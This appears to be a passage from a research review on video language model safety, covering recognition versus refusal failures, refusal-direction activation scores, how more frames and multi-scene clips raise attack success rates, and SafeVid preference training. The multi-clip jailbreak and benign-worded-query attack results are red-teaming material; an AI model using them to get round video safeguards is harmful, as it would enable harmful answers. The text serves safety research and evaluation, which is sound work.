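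Models that described clips better did not give fewer harmful answers. InternVL3.5 had the highest accuracy on the form, yet gave harmful answers to 49.1% of benign-worded queries with clips. Qwen2-VL's summaries were the most similar to the reference summaries, yet its attack success rate was the highest of the six, at 59.1%. This is weak evidence against recognition failure as the main cause, because there are only six models and they probably differ in refusal training as well as in vision. A more informative test would be to check whether a model gives more harmful answers about the clips it misdescribes.

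The form also records little about intent. A model can correctly report three people indoors, no weapon and no physical contact without recognising that they are burgling the house. MiniCPM-V's low score came entirely from counting people, which it got right only 38.9% of the time. It scored at least 93% on the other three fields.

Even the weapon scores are less impressive than they look. All six models were 96% to 98% accurate, but if most clips show no weapon, a model could score well by always answering "none". Macro-F1, which weights rare and common labels equally, was only 0.73 to 0.81.

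Zhang and colleagues tested recognition more directly in a separate check on 300 clips from Video-SafetyBench, comparing each model's account of the harmful intent in a clip with a reference explanation. Of the 1,800 responses, 1,619 (89.9%) matched the reference at least partly. The rate ranged from 82.3% for Qwen2-VL to 95.7% for MiniCPM-o.

Qwen2-VL missed the intent in 17.7% of the clips but gave harmful answers to 59.1% of benign-worded queries. Even if every missed clip had led to a harmful answer, about 41 of the 59 percentage points would remain unexplained. For the six models together, about 38 of 48 points would remain. These numbers are approximate because the 300 clips come from only one of the three test sets, but recognition failures would have to be much more common than this check suggests to explain most of the harmful answers.

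That might be possible, because a model asked to describe a clip may notice things it would miss while answering a user's question. The prompt for the form described the clip as coming from a "harmful-content benchmark", and the prompt for the summaries instructed the models to mention weapons, violence and threatening context. Ordinary users give no such hints, and *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that without them, models can leave out even plainly visible harm.

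### What harmful answers reveal about recognition

Harmful answers are evidence of what a model understood, and they don't depend on a special prompt. A model must usually have some idea of what a device is to explain how to use "the device shown in the video".

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMAligner*, tested four open image models on 972 harmful requests, each in a text-only version and a version that combined text with an image. GPT-5.4-mini judged that the two versions had the same intent in 97% of the harmful pairs. All four models refused less often when the request included an image. Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate, for example, fell from 82.0% to 49.8%. When the models did not refuse a request with an image, 83% to 98% of their answers, depending on the model, at least partly addressed the harmful intent. Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that the models' safety mechanism failed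 rather than their perception.

This conclusion goes a little too far. The answers show that the models usually identified what the request was about, but a model can identify an object and explain how to make it without recognising that doing so is dangerous. Answers that contain a warning are stronger evidence that the model recognised the harm. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026), a study of models that reason over several images, found answers that mentioned safety concerns and gave the harmful procedure anyway, which is a clear failure to refuse. More often, though, the model seemed to concentrate on the reasoning task and neglect safety, and in those cases it is hard to tell whether it had recognised the harm.

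Poor vision can make a model look safer. Lu and colleagues found that video models often misread the clips in their test set and so gave harmless answers. They expect some of their clips to become more dangerous as models improve. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* likewise found that models with a better understanding of the request had a higher attack success rate (ASR). A model that cannot tell what a device is will probably give a useless answer, while one that identifies the device but not the danger will give a harmful one. The first recognition failure lowers the ASR and the second raises it, so a better vision encoder could change the ASR in either direction.

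### HarmVideoBench and harm that is harder to see

V-DEAL's form covers only what is visible on screen. *HarmVideoBench* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand why a video is harmful. It contains 1,379 harmful videos from earlier datasets and from platforms such as YouTube and Bilibili, with three multiple-choice questions for each.

One question is about visible or audible evidence, such as an assault or a slogan on a sign. Another is about what the clip means as a whole, for instance whether its narration and editing mock the person on screen. The last requires knowledge from outside the clip. A gesture that looks ordinary may be an insult in a particular community, or a stunt may encourage dangerous imitation. An AI model drafted the questions. Human annotators discarded about a fifth of them and substantially rewrote 44% of the rest.

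Wu and colleagues tested 19 models on 12 frames and a transcript from each video. The table shows accuracy on the questions for some of these models. Guessing would score about 25%.

| | Evidence in the clip | Meaning of the clip | Context beyond the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 98.9% | 97.5% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 84.6% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.4% | 83.4% | 63.9% |
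| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.7% | 82.9% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 91.2% | 79.4% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 73.3% | 63.7% | 48.1% |

All 19 models did worst on context beyond the clip. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest scores, came within 3 points of the human annotators on evidence in the clip but was 30 points behind them on context. The annotators had an advantage because they already knew the test's policy on harm, and newer models have since appeared.

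The low scores of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct do not necessarily reflect poor visual recognition. After training on some of the test's questions, it scored 93.5% on evidence in the clip, up 20 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from learning how to answer this kind of question.

HarmVideoBench contains only harmful videos and does not test whether models refuse requests. A model might also pick the right explanation from a list but fail to produce it without the list. HarmVideoBench's results still limit what we can conclude from V-DEAL. The clips in V-DEAL's intent check come from Video-SafetyBench and were generated to show the harm, so V-DEAL's evidence for refusal failures is strongest for clips with plainly visible harm. When the harm depends on slang, history or a local stereotype, a model may well miss it.

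A model may also understand the clip and the question separately but fail to put them together. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) tested image models on cases where only the combination of image and text is harmful. The models reliably identified the relevant content in each but often failed to work out how the combination caused harm. V-DEAL's intent check covers only the clip, so it would miss this failure. A model could recognise that a clip shows people sneaking into a cinema and still not realise that the user wants to do the same.

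### Calculating a refusal direction

The last stage of V-DEAL looks at the models' activations. It uses a refusal direction, the average hidden state of refused inputs minus that of the other inputs, scaled to length 1:

w = (μ_refusal − μ_other) / ‖μ_refusal − μ_other‖

Here μ_refusal and μ_other are the two averages, and double bars mean a vector's length. The refusal score of a new input with hidden state h is the dot product w · h, which measures how far h lies along the refusal direction.

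Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation works the same way with two. Suppose the refused inputs average (5, 4) and the others (2, 0). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so w = (0.6, 0.8). The averages themselves score 6.2 and 1.2. Here are three invented inputs:

| Input | Hidden state | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful query, no clip | (5, 3) | 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4 |
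| Benign-worded query, no clip | (2, 1) | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 |
| Benign-worded query with harmful clip | (3, 2) | 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4 |

In this example, the clip moves the benign-worded query toward refusal, but not as far as harmful words would. The score doesn't measure differences at right angles to w, so hidden states as far apart as (3, 2) and (7, −1) both score 3.4.

Zhang and colleagues estimated the direction from text prompts and from images with text, without using any videos. They estimated it at the last text token in every layer, kept the four layers that best separated refusals from other responses, and averaged those layers' scores.

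### Refusal scores in the six models

The table shows each model's average refusal score, with its refusal rate in brackets. The scales differ between models, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Model | Benign-worded, no clip | Harmful, no clip | Benign-worded with clip | Harmful with clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | −0.06 (91.3%) | 0.08 (83.0%) | −0.15 (13.8%) | −0.09 (56.0%) |
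| Qwen2.5-VL | −0.11 (57.2%) | 0.01 (77.0%) | −0.13 (19.8%) | −0.12 (61.9%) |
| InternVideo2.5 | 18.2 (22.3%) | 30.9 (81.5%) | 20.7 (19.4%) | 27.3 (53.8%) |
| InternVL3.5 | −19.3 (35.5%) | 3.7 (82.7%) | −0.2 (10.1%) | 30.2 (53.1%) |
| MiniCPM-o | −8.1 (6.7%) | 42.0 (64.9%) | 10.8 (19.3%) | 49.3 (69.5%) |
| MiniCPM-V | 4.2 (35.8%) | 23.9 (73.2%) | 9.7 (2.9%) | 16.9 (24.0%) |

In all six models, a benign-worded query with a harmful clip scores lower than a harmful query with or without a clip. Adding the harmful clip raises the benign-worded query's score in four models but lowers it in the two Qwen models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that harmful video activates refusal more weakly than harmful text does, often too weakly for the model to refuse.

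The scores do help distinguish video requests that a model refused from those it did not. If we pick one of each, the refused request has the higher score 85% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. But some random directions also do fairly well. In a sample of 200, the cutoff for the best 5% was 75% to 83%. For Qwen2.5-VL, the refusal direction reached 85%, only about 6 points above that cutoff.

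Comparing scores with and without a clip is riskier. When clips were added to harmful queries, InternVL3.5's average score rose from 3.7 to 30.2, but its refusal rate fell from 82.7% to 53.1%. If the score measured the tendency to refuse equally well in both conditions, the refusal rate should have risen too.

One possible reason is that visual input shifts the score whether or not it is harmful. D'Incà and colleagues found that harmless and harmful images both scored high on a refusal direction taken from text, most clearly in Gemma 3. In InternVL3.5, the direction barely separated harmless from harmful images until they corrected for the general effect of visual input. In the invented example, any clip, harmless or harmful, might add (1, 1) to the hidden state. That would raise the benign-worded query's score from 2.0 to 3.4, the same increase we might otherwise attribute to harmful content.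 V-DEAL has no condition with harmless clips, so its results don't rule this out.

The score at which a model starts to refuse may also differ between text and video. For image models, Zhang, Li and colleagues had to estimate this threshold separately for text alone and for text with images. If the same is true of video, a score high enough for a refusal in a text conversation may be too low when the conversation includes a video.

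Other studies that don't rely on V-DEAL's scores also support the idea that text triggers refusals more easily. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, kept the content of requests the same and found a weaker refusal signal for text plus video than for text alone. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten image models with harmless questions about harmful images, and nine of them refused less than 26% of the time. They generally refused more often, 10% to 60% of the time, when the image contained written text. A low refusal rate is desirable for harmless questions, but the comparison suggests that readable words trigger refusals more than harmful pictures do.

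### Testing cause and effect

Low V-DEAL scores tend to go with fewer refusals, but this correlation doesn't show that raising a score would make the model refuse. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this in four image models. They took harmless requests with images and pushed the models' activations along a refusal direction derived from text. The models then refused 68% to 92% of the requests, compared with 0% to 8% after pushes of the same size in the opposite direction and 0% to 18% after pushes at right angles.

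The refusal mechanism that these models learned from text therefore still works when an image is present. In Qwen2.5-VL, 91.6% of harmful text requests lay beyond the refusal threshold, compared with 42.6% of harmful requests with images. The experiment doesn't show why so many requests with images didn't reach the threshold. The model may not have recognised the harm, or it may have recognised it without activating the refusal direction.

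A single direction may also be too simple a measure. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that changing activations along one direction reduces a complex set of refusal behaviours to a single crude control. A video model might have a separate response to harmful footage that a direction estimated from text and still images would not capture.

Zhang and colleagues also prompted their six video models to examine the clip before answering, and the average ASR on benign-worded queries fell below 1%. They take this as evidence for refusal failure, since the models could evidently refuse once told to examine the clip. But the prompt also told them to refuse whenever they were unsure, which would reduce harmful answers even from a model that had not recognised the harm.

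A better test would combine V-DEAL with the method that Zhao and colleagues used on text models. Researchers could measure harmfulness and refusal separately while a video model processes a harmlessly worded query, and include harmless clips to correct for the effect of video in general. A high harmfulness score with a low refusal score would mean that the model had recognised the harm without refusing, while low scores on both would mean that it probably had not recognised the harm.

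## What more frames and longer videos change

Several studies varied how much of a clip a video model receives, and most found that refusals fell as the amount grew. A longer or more densely sampled clip differs from a short one in several ways, so these results don't establish that time itself weakens refusal. Suppose a user uploads a two-minute clip of people slipping into a cinema through a fire exit. A model that takes 16 frames gets one every 7.5 seconds. Taking 64 frames gives it four times as many visual tokens and may also show it somebody wedging the door open. A ten-minute clip may bring more frames and more footage of people sneaking in. If the model still takes only 16 frames, the gaps between them widen, and it may miss the door altogether.

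### Frame counts and frame rates

Liu and colleagues gave four large models between 1 and 64 frames of each ten-second clip in Video-SafetyBench. The attack success rate (ASR) of Qwen2.5-VL-72B on benign-worded queries rose from 66.9% with 1 frame to 77.2% with 64. The ASR of LLaVA-Video-72B changed the most, from 52.0% to 72.0% on harmful queries. But most of the harmful answers did not depend on the extra frames, since Qwen2.5-VL-72B reached 87% of its 64-frame ASR with a single frame.

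Sun and colleagues varied the frame rate for four smaller models, using harmful queries with real harmful clips. A typical clip lasted 53 seconds, so the lowest rate produced about 7 frames and the highest around 200. The table shows the DSR.

| Model | No clip | One frame every 8 seconds | One frame per second | Four frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA3-2B | 89.3% | 25.5% | 18.4% | 15.7% |
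| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 88.2% | 40.0% | 31.2% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 77.1% | 73.2% | 54.0% | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.1% | 62.9% | 57.3% | 55.9% |

The DSR fell at every step in all four models, but most of the drop came at different points in the two families. VideoLLaMA3-2B lost 64 points with the first seven or so frames and only 10 more at the highest rate. Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost 4 points with the first few frames and another 26 as the rate rose. Sun and colleagues suspect that VideoLLaMA3 does badly at every frame rate because its developers did not use reinforcement learning. That is plausible, but the families also differ in many other ways.

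The frame rate can also change which model looks safer. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 10 points higher than the 7-billion-parameter version at one frame every eight seconds, but 8 points lower at four frames per second.

### More frames of the same thing

To separate the effect of frame count from that of content, Sun and colleagues turned harmful still images from VLGuard into ten-second videos and had the models sample 1 to 60 frames from each. Every frame showed essentially the same picture, so extra frames added tokens but almost no information. The DSR hardly changed, with a standard deviation across frame counts that averaged 0.81 percentage points over the five models tested. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's DSR fell from 52.6% with 1 frame to 50.9% with 60, compared with a 26-point drop in the frame-rate test.

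This is good but not conclusive evidence that more visual tokens do little harm on their own, at least up to 60 frames. The paper calls these videos static in one place but says in another that the researchers added motion to the images, so the frames may not have been identical. Some video models also merge similar visual tokens, so in those models 60 copies of a picture would add fewer tokens than 60 different frames.

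Liu and colleagues' results are harder to explain. They describe the rise in Qwen2.5-VL-72B's ASR as nearly linear up to 64 frames. In a ten-second clip, 64 frames are about 0.16 seconds apart and neighbouring ones look almost the same, so new content can't easily explain why the ASR kept rising. Larger models may respond differently to the number of frames itself, or small movements may matter more than they seem to.

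*Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared videos that showed one to four different scenes related to a harmful request. When the question stated the request, increasing the number of scenes from one to four raised the attack success rate from 50.8% to 68.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 46.2% to 58.1% for InternVL3.5-8B. Doubling the frame rate from four to eight frames per second, with the scenes unchanged, made almost no difference in the four Qwen models tested.

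They also showed four models the same scene several times, this time with the harmful aim in the video rather than the question. The ASR of Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed between 62% and 65% with two, three or four copies, compared with about 80% for the same number of different scenes. So a longer video with more frames did not raise the ASR when it contained nothing new.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an ASR of 69.0% with a single copy of the scene and a lower ASR with two. In the other three models, the second copy lowered the ASR by 17 to 22 points. Kang and colleagues don't explain why a second copy would lower the ASR. Some other difference between the conditions may be involved, so the flat scores from two copies to four are more trustworthy than the gap between repeated and different scenes.

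The effect of different scenes was also much smaller in some newer models. Going from one scene to four added 2 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 4 for Qwen3-VL-32B. When the question stated the request, going from one scene to five added less than 2 points for the commercial models GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Harmful content, varied content and the video format

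Four different scenes about a crime are more varied than one scene, and they also contain more material about the crime. Kang and colleagues attribute the rise in ASR to the variety, but their experiment can't separate its effect from that of the extra material.

In Sun and colleagues' rough comparison, the DSR was 5.4 points higher on average with harmless clips than with harmful ones, somewhat less than the 7.4% the paper reports. The two sets of clips were almost equally long, so the number of frames doesn't explain the difference.

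Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost about 6 points when harmful clips replaced harmless ones, compared with 26 as the frame rate rose. If only harmful content mattered, raising the frame rate should not reduce the score more than replacing the whole clip. Any varied footage may weaken refusals, whether or not it shows harm. Repeating the frame-rate test with harmless clips would settle this, but neither Sun and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues did so.

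Sun and colleagues also compared three ways of showing a clip: its middle frame, nine frames shrunk into a single picture of the same size, and the same nine frames as a video. The table shows the DSR for each.

| Model | Middle frame | Nine frames in one picture | Nine frames as video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.6% | 63.5% | 60.1% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 55.6% | 43.8% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 73.5% | 64.9% | 62.6% |
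| VideoLLaMA3-2B | 35.1% | 28.8% | 23.2% |

The middle frame and the nine-frame picture are the same size, so they should take up about the same number of tokens. The DSR was still 7 points lower on average with the nine-frame picture, which supports the idea that more content weakens refusals. A simpler explanation for part of the drop may be that the middle frame could miss the harmful event. The model would then receive an ordinary picture with a harmful question, and we know that harmless footage weakens refusals less.

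Scores fell by another 5 points on average when the nine frames were shown as a video. The events are the same, but the frames are larger and more detailed and take up more tokens, and the model processes them as video. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to the richer content that a model extracts from video. The format itself may also matter. When Kang and colleagues passed frames from their videos to four models as separate images, the ASR was 14 to 26 points lower than with the videos, and using 32 images instead of 8 made little difference. Refusal training that covers images better than video would produce this pattern.

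### Clip length

Sun and colleagues also broke down their results by clip length, sampling one frame per second.

| Model | Up to 60 seconds | 61–120 seconds | 121–360 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA3-2B | 19.4% | 16.1% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 56.1% | 50.0% | 47.9% |

Longer clips had a lower DSR, but only 367 of the 3,800 clips were longer than two minutes. With so few, the 4-point drop for VideoLLaMA3-2B could be due to chance, but the 8-point drop for Qwen2.5-VL-3B is probably real.

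Long clips differed from short ones in more than length. At a fixed frame rate, a longer clip supplies more frames. Long harmful clips also contain more harmful footage, because they were made by joining pieces that had each been labelled harmful. Some types of harm may also be more common in long clips.

The number of frames could account for the whole effect of video length. By a rough estimate from the published distribution of lengths, clips in the longest group lasted over seven times as long as those in the shortest. In the frame-rate test, Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost 6.6 points and VideoLLaMA3-2B lost 2.7 when the rate only quadrupled, from one to four frames per second. A better test of length would give models the same number of frames from short and long clips and keep the amount of harmful footage constant.

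None of these experiments used videos longer than six minutes, so they say little about films, lectures or hours of security footage.

### Harm that never reaches the answer

A model that receives too little of a video can fail in the opposite way. For example, a user may rely on the model's summary of a long recording to mention an assault, and the model may leave the assault out. The user has done nothing wrong, and a refusal would not help.

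Cao and colleagues identify three stages at which a model can lose such content. The first is frame sampling. Suppose an event lasts d seconds, starts at a random moment, and the gap between frames is g seconds. The chance that at least one frame shows the event is d/g, or 100% if d is larger than g. In the two-minute cinema clip, 16 frames leave gaps of 7.5 seconds, so a 3-second event has a 40% chance of appearing. With 64 frames, the gap is under 2 seconds, so at least one frame always shows the event. In an hour-long recording, 32 frames leave gaps of nearly two minutes.

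Content can also disappear when the model merges neighbouring visual tokens, often by averaging them. If one of four merged tokens represents a knife and the other three represent a wall, their average mostly represents the wall.

Finally, the language model may make little use of the encoder's output. Cao and colleagues compared LLaVA-Video-7B with its vision encoder on 100 harmless and 100 harmful videos for each of three types of harm. Both did well on the harmless videos, but the full model identified far fewer of the harmful ones. This shows that the encoder's vectors contained information that didn't affect the model's answers. It doesn't show that refusal training or the language model's prior expectations suppressed that information, since the model may never have learned to use it.

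The main experiment tested five open models from 2024 on 200 ordinary videos with added violence, crime or pornography that people could easily see. It measured the omission rate, the share of these videos for which the model failed to report the harmful content. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Where the harm appears | Violence | Crime | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefly | 99% | 91% | 100% |
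| In a small part of every frame | 98% | 87% | 76% |
| Across every frame, along with other footage | 93% | 82% | 93% |

The last row suggests that sparse sampling isn't the main problem for these models. Every sampled frame contained the harm, yet the average omission rate was only about 7 points lower than when the harm appeared briefly. For LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, it was 100% in both cases. ShareGPT4Video, which selects key frames instead of sampling at regular intervals, missed 98% of the brief cases, and Cao and colleagues conclude that it still takes too few frames. But it also missed 95% of the cases with harm in every frame, so better sampling would probably have helped it very little.

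The paper presents its results as a problem with summaries, but the researchers measured omissions by asking each model directly whether the video contained violence, crime or pornography, and counting a "no" as an omission. This should be easier than writing a summary, because the question names what to look for. But a model that tends to answer "no" to any such question would get a high omission rate regardless of what it had recognised. LLaVA-Video-7B clearly responded to what was on screen, since its omission rate fell below 20% once the harm filled at least a quarter of the picture. There is less evidence of this for some of the other models.

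A "yes" did not always mean that the model had understood the video either. When Cao and colleagues asked for details, the model often gave a time beyond the end of the video or described something harmless. In one example, it placed a theft 59 minutes into a video under two minutes long and described a woman talking in a hospital.

More frames would catch only some kinds of missed harm. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026), a study of safety filters for generated video, separates harm that falls between sampled frames from harm visible only in motion. Checking 97 frames per clip catches the first kind. When the harm was visible only in motion, people shown single frames from the clips rejected 5.4% of those frames, about the same as for control frames (4.6%). A filter that examines frames one at a time has nothing to detect in such clips, however many frames it checks.

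### Why more frames can help recognition and hurt refusal

Because a model that misreads a clip often gives a harmless answer, more frames could raise the ASR on benign-worded queries just by improving recognition. As a rough approximation,

ASR = u × (1 − r)

where u is the share of clips the model understands well enough to answer the question, and r is the share of those cases in which it refuses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model understands 70% of clips from one frame and refuses 40% of the time when it does. Its ASR is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. If more frames raise its understanding to 90% and its tendency to refuse stays the same, the ASR rises to 54%. The model has become more dangerous without becoming any less inclined to refuse. To bring the ASR back to 42%, it would have to refuse 53% of the time.

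This would fit the finding by Zhang and colleagues that models usually recognised the harm in a clip but often answered anyway. If a model reliably refused whatever it recognised as harmful, more frames should lower its ASR.

The same explanation works less well for harmful queries. LLaVA-Video-72B's ASR on harmful queries rose by 20 points with more frames, and the DSR of all four of Sun and colleagues' models fell. The text of a harmful query already makes its aim clear, so refusal shouldn't depend on the clip, and a clearer view of the harm should make refusal more likely. In these cases, the additional footage does seem to weaken refusal itself.

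Kang and colleagues found some evidence of this inside four models. They compared hidden states at the last input token with those for refused harmful videos and for harmless videos. As they added different scenes without changing the question, the hidden states moved away from those of the refused videos toward those of the harmless ones. The comparison is only suggestive because it used a two-dimensional projection of vectors with thousands of dimensions. It also can't show whether the models had stopped recognising the harm or had recognised it without refusing.

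Developers may therefore face a trade-off when they choose a frame rate. A moderation tool needs enough frames to catch brief events, but in a chat assistant built on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, raising the rate from one frame per second to four would lower the DSR from 54.0% to 47.4%. The size of the trade-off is unclear because these studies measured recognition and refusal on different clips. A direct test would vary the number of frames and, at each setting, ask the same model both to describe a clip and to answer a harmful question about it.

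## Turning text safety data into video training data

Safety examples with video are scarce, but public datasets contain many thousands of harmful text requests with safe answers, and text models can write more. Two methods from 2025 use text to make training data for video models. SafeVid, by Wang and colleagues, describes real videos in words so that a text model can write safe answers about them. SEA, by Lu and colleagues, starts with harmful text requests and computes vectors that stand in for videos, so it needs no footage.

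### How SafeVid selects and describes videos

Wang and colleagues took their videos from InternVid-10M-FLT, a large collection of captioned YouTube clips. They dropped videos that were no longer available or had captions of ten words or fewer, then sampled up to 50,000 from each of the collection's categories. GPT-4 sorted these by caption into 30 types of scene, such as forests, laboratories and fighting games. To find typical examples of each scene, the researchers used the VideoCLIP model to compute an embedding for each video, averaged the embeddings within each scene, and kept the videos closest to their scene's average, 12,377 in total.

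Three video models (LLaVA-NeXT-Video, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5) then described each video, and GPT-4 merged the three descriptions into one, removing repetition, reconciling contradictions and cutting details that seemed invented. Suppose one model describes people walking through a side door of a cinema, another describes a crowd in an alley, and the third adds a dog that isn't there. The merged text might read, "Several people walk from an alley through the side door of a cinema." GPT-4 apparently worked from the three texts alone, so it could notice that only one model had mentioned a dog but couldn't check the clip for one.

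### How SafeVid writes questions and answers

Wang and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Pro to write the questions, partly because it seldom refused to write questions of this kind. They gave it a video's description, the type of scene and the definition of one kind of bad answer, such as hate speech, copyright infringement or invented facts. Gemini wrote three questions likely to draw out that kind of answer and then picked the best one. They repeated this for each kind of bad answer on every video, producing about 350,000 questions, or roughly 28 per video.

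Each question needed a rejected answer and a chosen one. For the rejected answer, the researchers gave the video and the question to LLaVA-NeXT-Video, which had weak safety training, and used its response. GPT-4 wrote the chosen answer from the question, the description, the rejected answer and a set of guidelines. Under these guidelines, it was supposed to put safety first, stick to the description, admit uncertainty, and explain the risk and suggest something safer rather than simply refuse. For a question about getting into the cinema without paying, the rejected answer might point out the side door, while the chosen one might explain that this is illegal and mention cheap weekday tickets.

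Some of the rejected answers were probably safe. LLaVA-NeXT-Video gave safe answers to 54% of test questions written in much the same way. If it did about as well on the training questions, roughly half of the pairs contrast its safe answer with a safe and more thorough one from GPT-4. Wang and colleagues don't describe removing such pairs. Training on them can still improve answer quality, but it teaches the model little about when to refuse.

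The finished dataset, SafeVid-350K, is public on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

### The preference loss

SafeVid trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). For each answer y to a question q about a video v, DPO compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy from before the training, π_ref:

r(y) = log [ π(y | v, q) / π_ref(y | v, q) ]

This log-ratio is positive if training has made the answer more probable and negative if it has made it less probable. The loss for one pair is

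loss = −log σ( β · [ r(chosen) − r(rejected) ] )

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t), a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues set β to 0.1.

At the start, the two copies of the model are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5 = 0.693. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The chosen answer is now about 7.4 times as probable as before, and the rejected answer about a twentieth as probable. The log-ratios differ by 5, so the loss is −log σ(0.1 × 5) = −log 0.622 = 0.474.

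Only the difference between the log-ratios matters. If they were −1 and −6, the loss would still be 0.474, even though the chosen answer would have become less probable. DPO can therefore lower the loss mainly by suppressing the rejected answer, and the loss does not determine what the model writes instead. The value of β controls how far the model moves from its starting point. With β at 0.5, log-ratios of +2 and −3 would give a loss of 0.079, so further changes would reduce it little, whereas at 0.1 training keeps pushing the two answers apart.

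The loss also compares only two answers to the same question about the same clip, so a model can lower it by learning which questions sound risky, without using the video. For still images, *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) adds pairs that contrast in the image, and reports a better balance between safety and needless refusals than the training data it was compared with.

Wang and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for one pass over the data. They froze each model's vision encoder, so training could change how the rest of the model used visual information but not what the encoder extracted.

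### Results on SafeVidBench

To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues built a test called SafeVidBench. Its standard set has 1,380 questions, two for each combination of 23 kinds of harm and the 30 types of scene. People then rewrote every question to make the harmful aim harder to spot, which gave a second set of the same size. The test shares no videos or questions with the training data. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o rated safe.

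| Model | Standard questions, before training | Standard questions, after | Rewritten questions, before training | Rewritten questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 54.0% | 96.4% | 46.2% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.0% | 95.9% | 59.8% | 89.8% |

On the standard questions, these large gains put both models ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (87.8%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (89.5%), two commercial models from 2024. On the rewritten questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (88.9%).

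But the standard questions came from nearly the same procedure as the training questions, so the models may have learned to recognise the kind of question Gemini writes. The rewritten questions partly test this. Before training, LLaVA-NeXT-Video was 1.2 times as likely to give an unsafe answer to a rewritten question as to a standard one. After training, it was 3.9 times as likely. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the ratio rose from 1.8 to 2.5. Training therefore helped more on the questions that resembled the training data. This could happen with any training data, though, because easy failures tend to disappear before hard ones.

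The weakest category after training was "extreme threat". LLaVA-NeXT-Video gave safe answers to only 68.3% of the rewritten questions in this category, up from 21.7%. The category seems to have just 60 questions, so the figure is rough, but it means the model still answered 19 of them unsafely.

SafeVidBench also ranks models differently from other tests. GPT-4o scored 55.3% on the standard questions, far below the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but was about 16 points safer than that model in the tests by Sun and colleagues. Perhaps the judge's standard for a safe answer resembled the guidelines GPT-4 followed when writing the chosen answers, which call for explicit warnings and advice. A model trained on those answers would then have an advantage over one that is equally careful in a different style.

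Wang and colleagues repeated the training with fractions of the dataset from 0.3% upward. Using 10% to 20% of the data brought large gains on the standard questions. Adding the rest helped more on the two harder tests, one with rewritten questions and one with still images.

### Transfer to images and text

Wang and colleagues also ran both models on existing tests that contain no video. Those results are better evidence that the training generalizes. The table shows the share of unsafe answers before and after training.

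| Test | Input | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLBreakBench, base set | Image and text | 68.0% → 16.5% | 24.2% → 3.9% |
| VLBreakBench, challenge set | Image and text | 63.8% → 43.6% | 63.8% → 28.7% |
| MM-SafetyBench, pictures with written words | Image and text | 58.0% → 25.7% | 31.8% → 18.1% |
| JailBreakV-28K, small version | Image and text | 69.6% → 48.9% | 33.9% → 8.2% |
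| HarmEval | Text | 25.3% → 6.0% | 13.8% → 5.5% |
| StrongReject | Text | 99.0% → 77.3% | 22.7% → 0.3% |

Every score improved, including those on text alone. This makes it less likely that the models only learned to recognise Gemini's questions. It also makes it harder to say that SafeVid repairs a weakness specific to video. Before training, LLaVA-NeXT-Video gave unsafe answers to 99% of the StrongReject requests, which contain no images or video, so it had hardly any refusal behaviour to carry over to video. Much of its improvement on video may come from safety training it should have had in text. Wang and colleagues did not check this by training the same model on the same questions and answers, with the written descriptions in place of the videos, and then testing it on video.

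### False refusals and other abilities

Wang and colleagues report a "helpful rate" to show that the trained models don't simply refuse everything. They define it as the ability to answer harmless requests usefully, but judging by the published figures, it seems to measure how useful the models' safe answers to harmful requests are. Before training, LLaVA-NeXT-Video answered three of StrongReject's 313 requests safely (0.96%), and its helpful rate was 66.67%, or two out of three. After training, it gave 71 safe answers and its helpful rate was 100%, although the other 242 answers were unsafe. The figures for the small version of JailBreakV-28K fit the same pattern. This is sensible to measure, and it suggests that the models learned to explain and advise as GPT-4 did. But it isn't a false refusal rate, so the results don't show how the trained models treat harmless requests, such as a cinema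 manager asking how to keep people from using the fire exit.

Changes in general ability were mixed. On MMBench-Video, a test of video understanding, LLaVA-NeXT-Video's average perception score rose from 0.98 to 1.11, while its average reasoning score fell from 1.14 to 0.99. Qwen2.5-VL's averages both fell from 1.31, to 1.27 for perception and 1.24 for reasoning. Wang and colleagues describe the overall loss of general ability as minimal.

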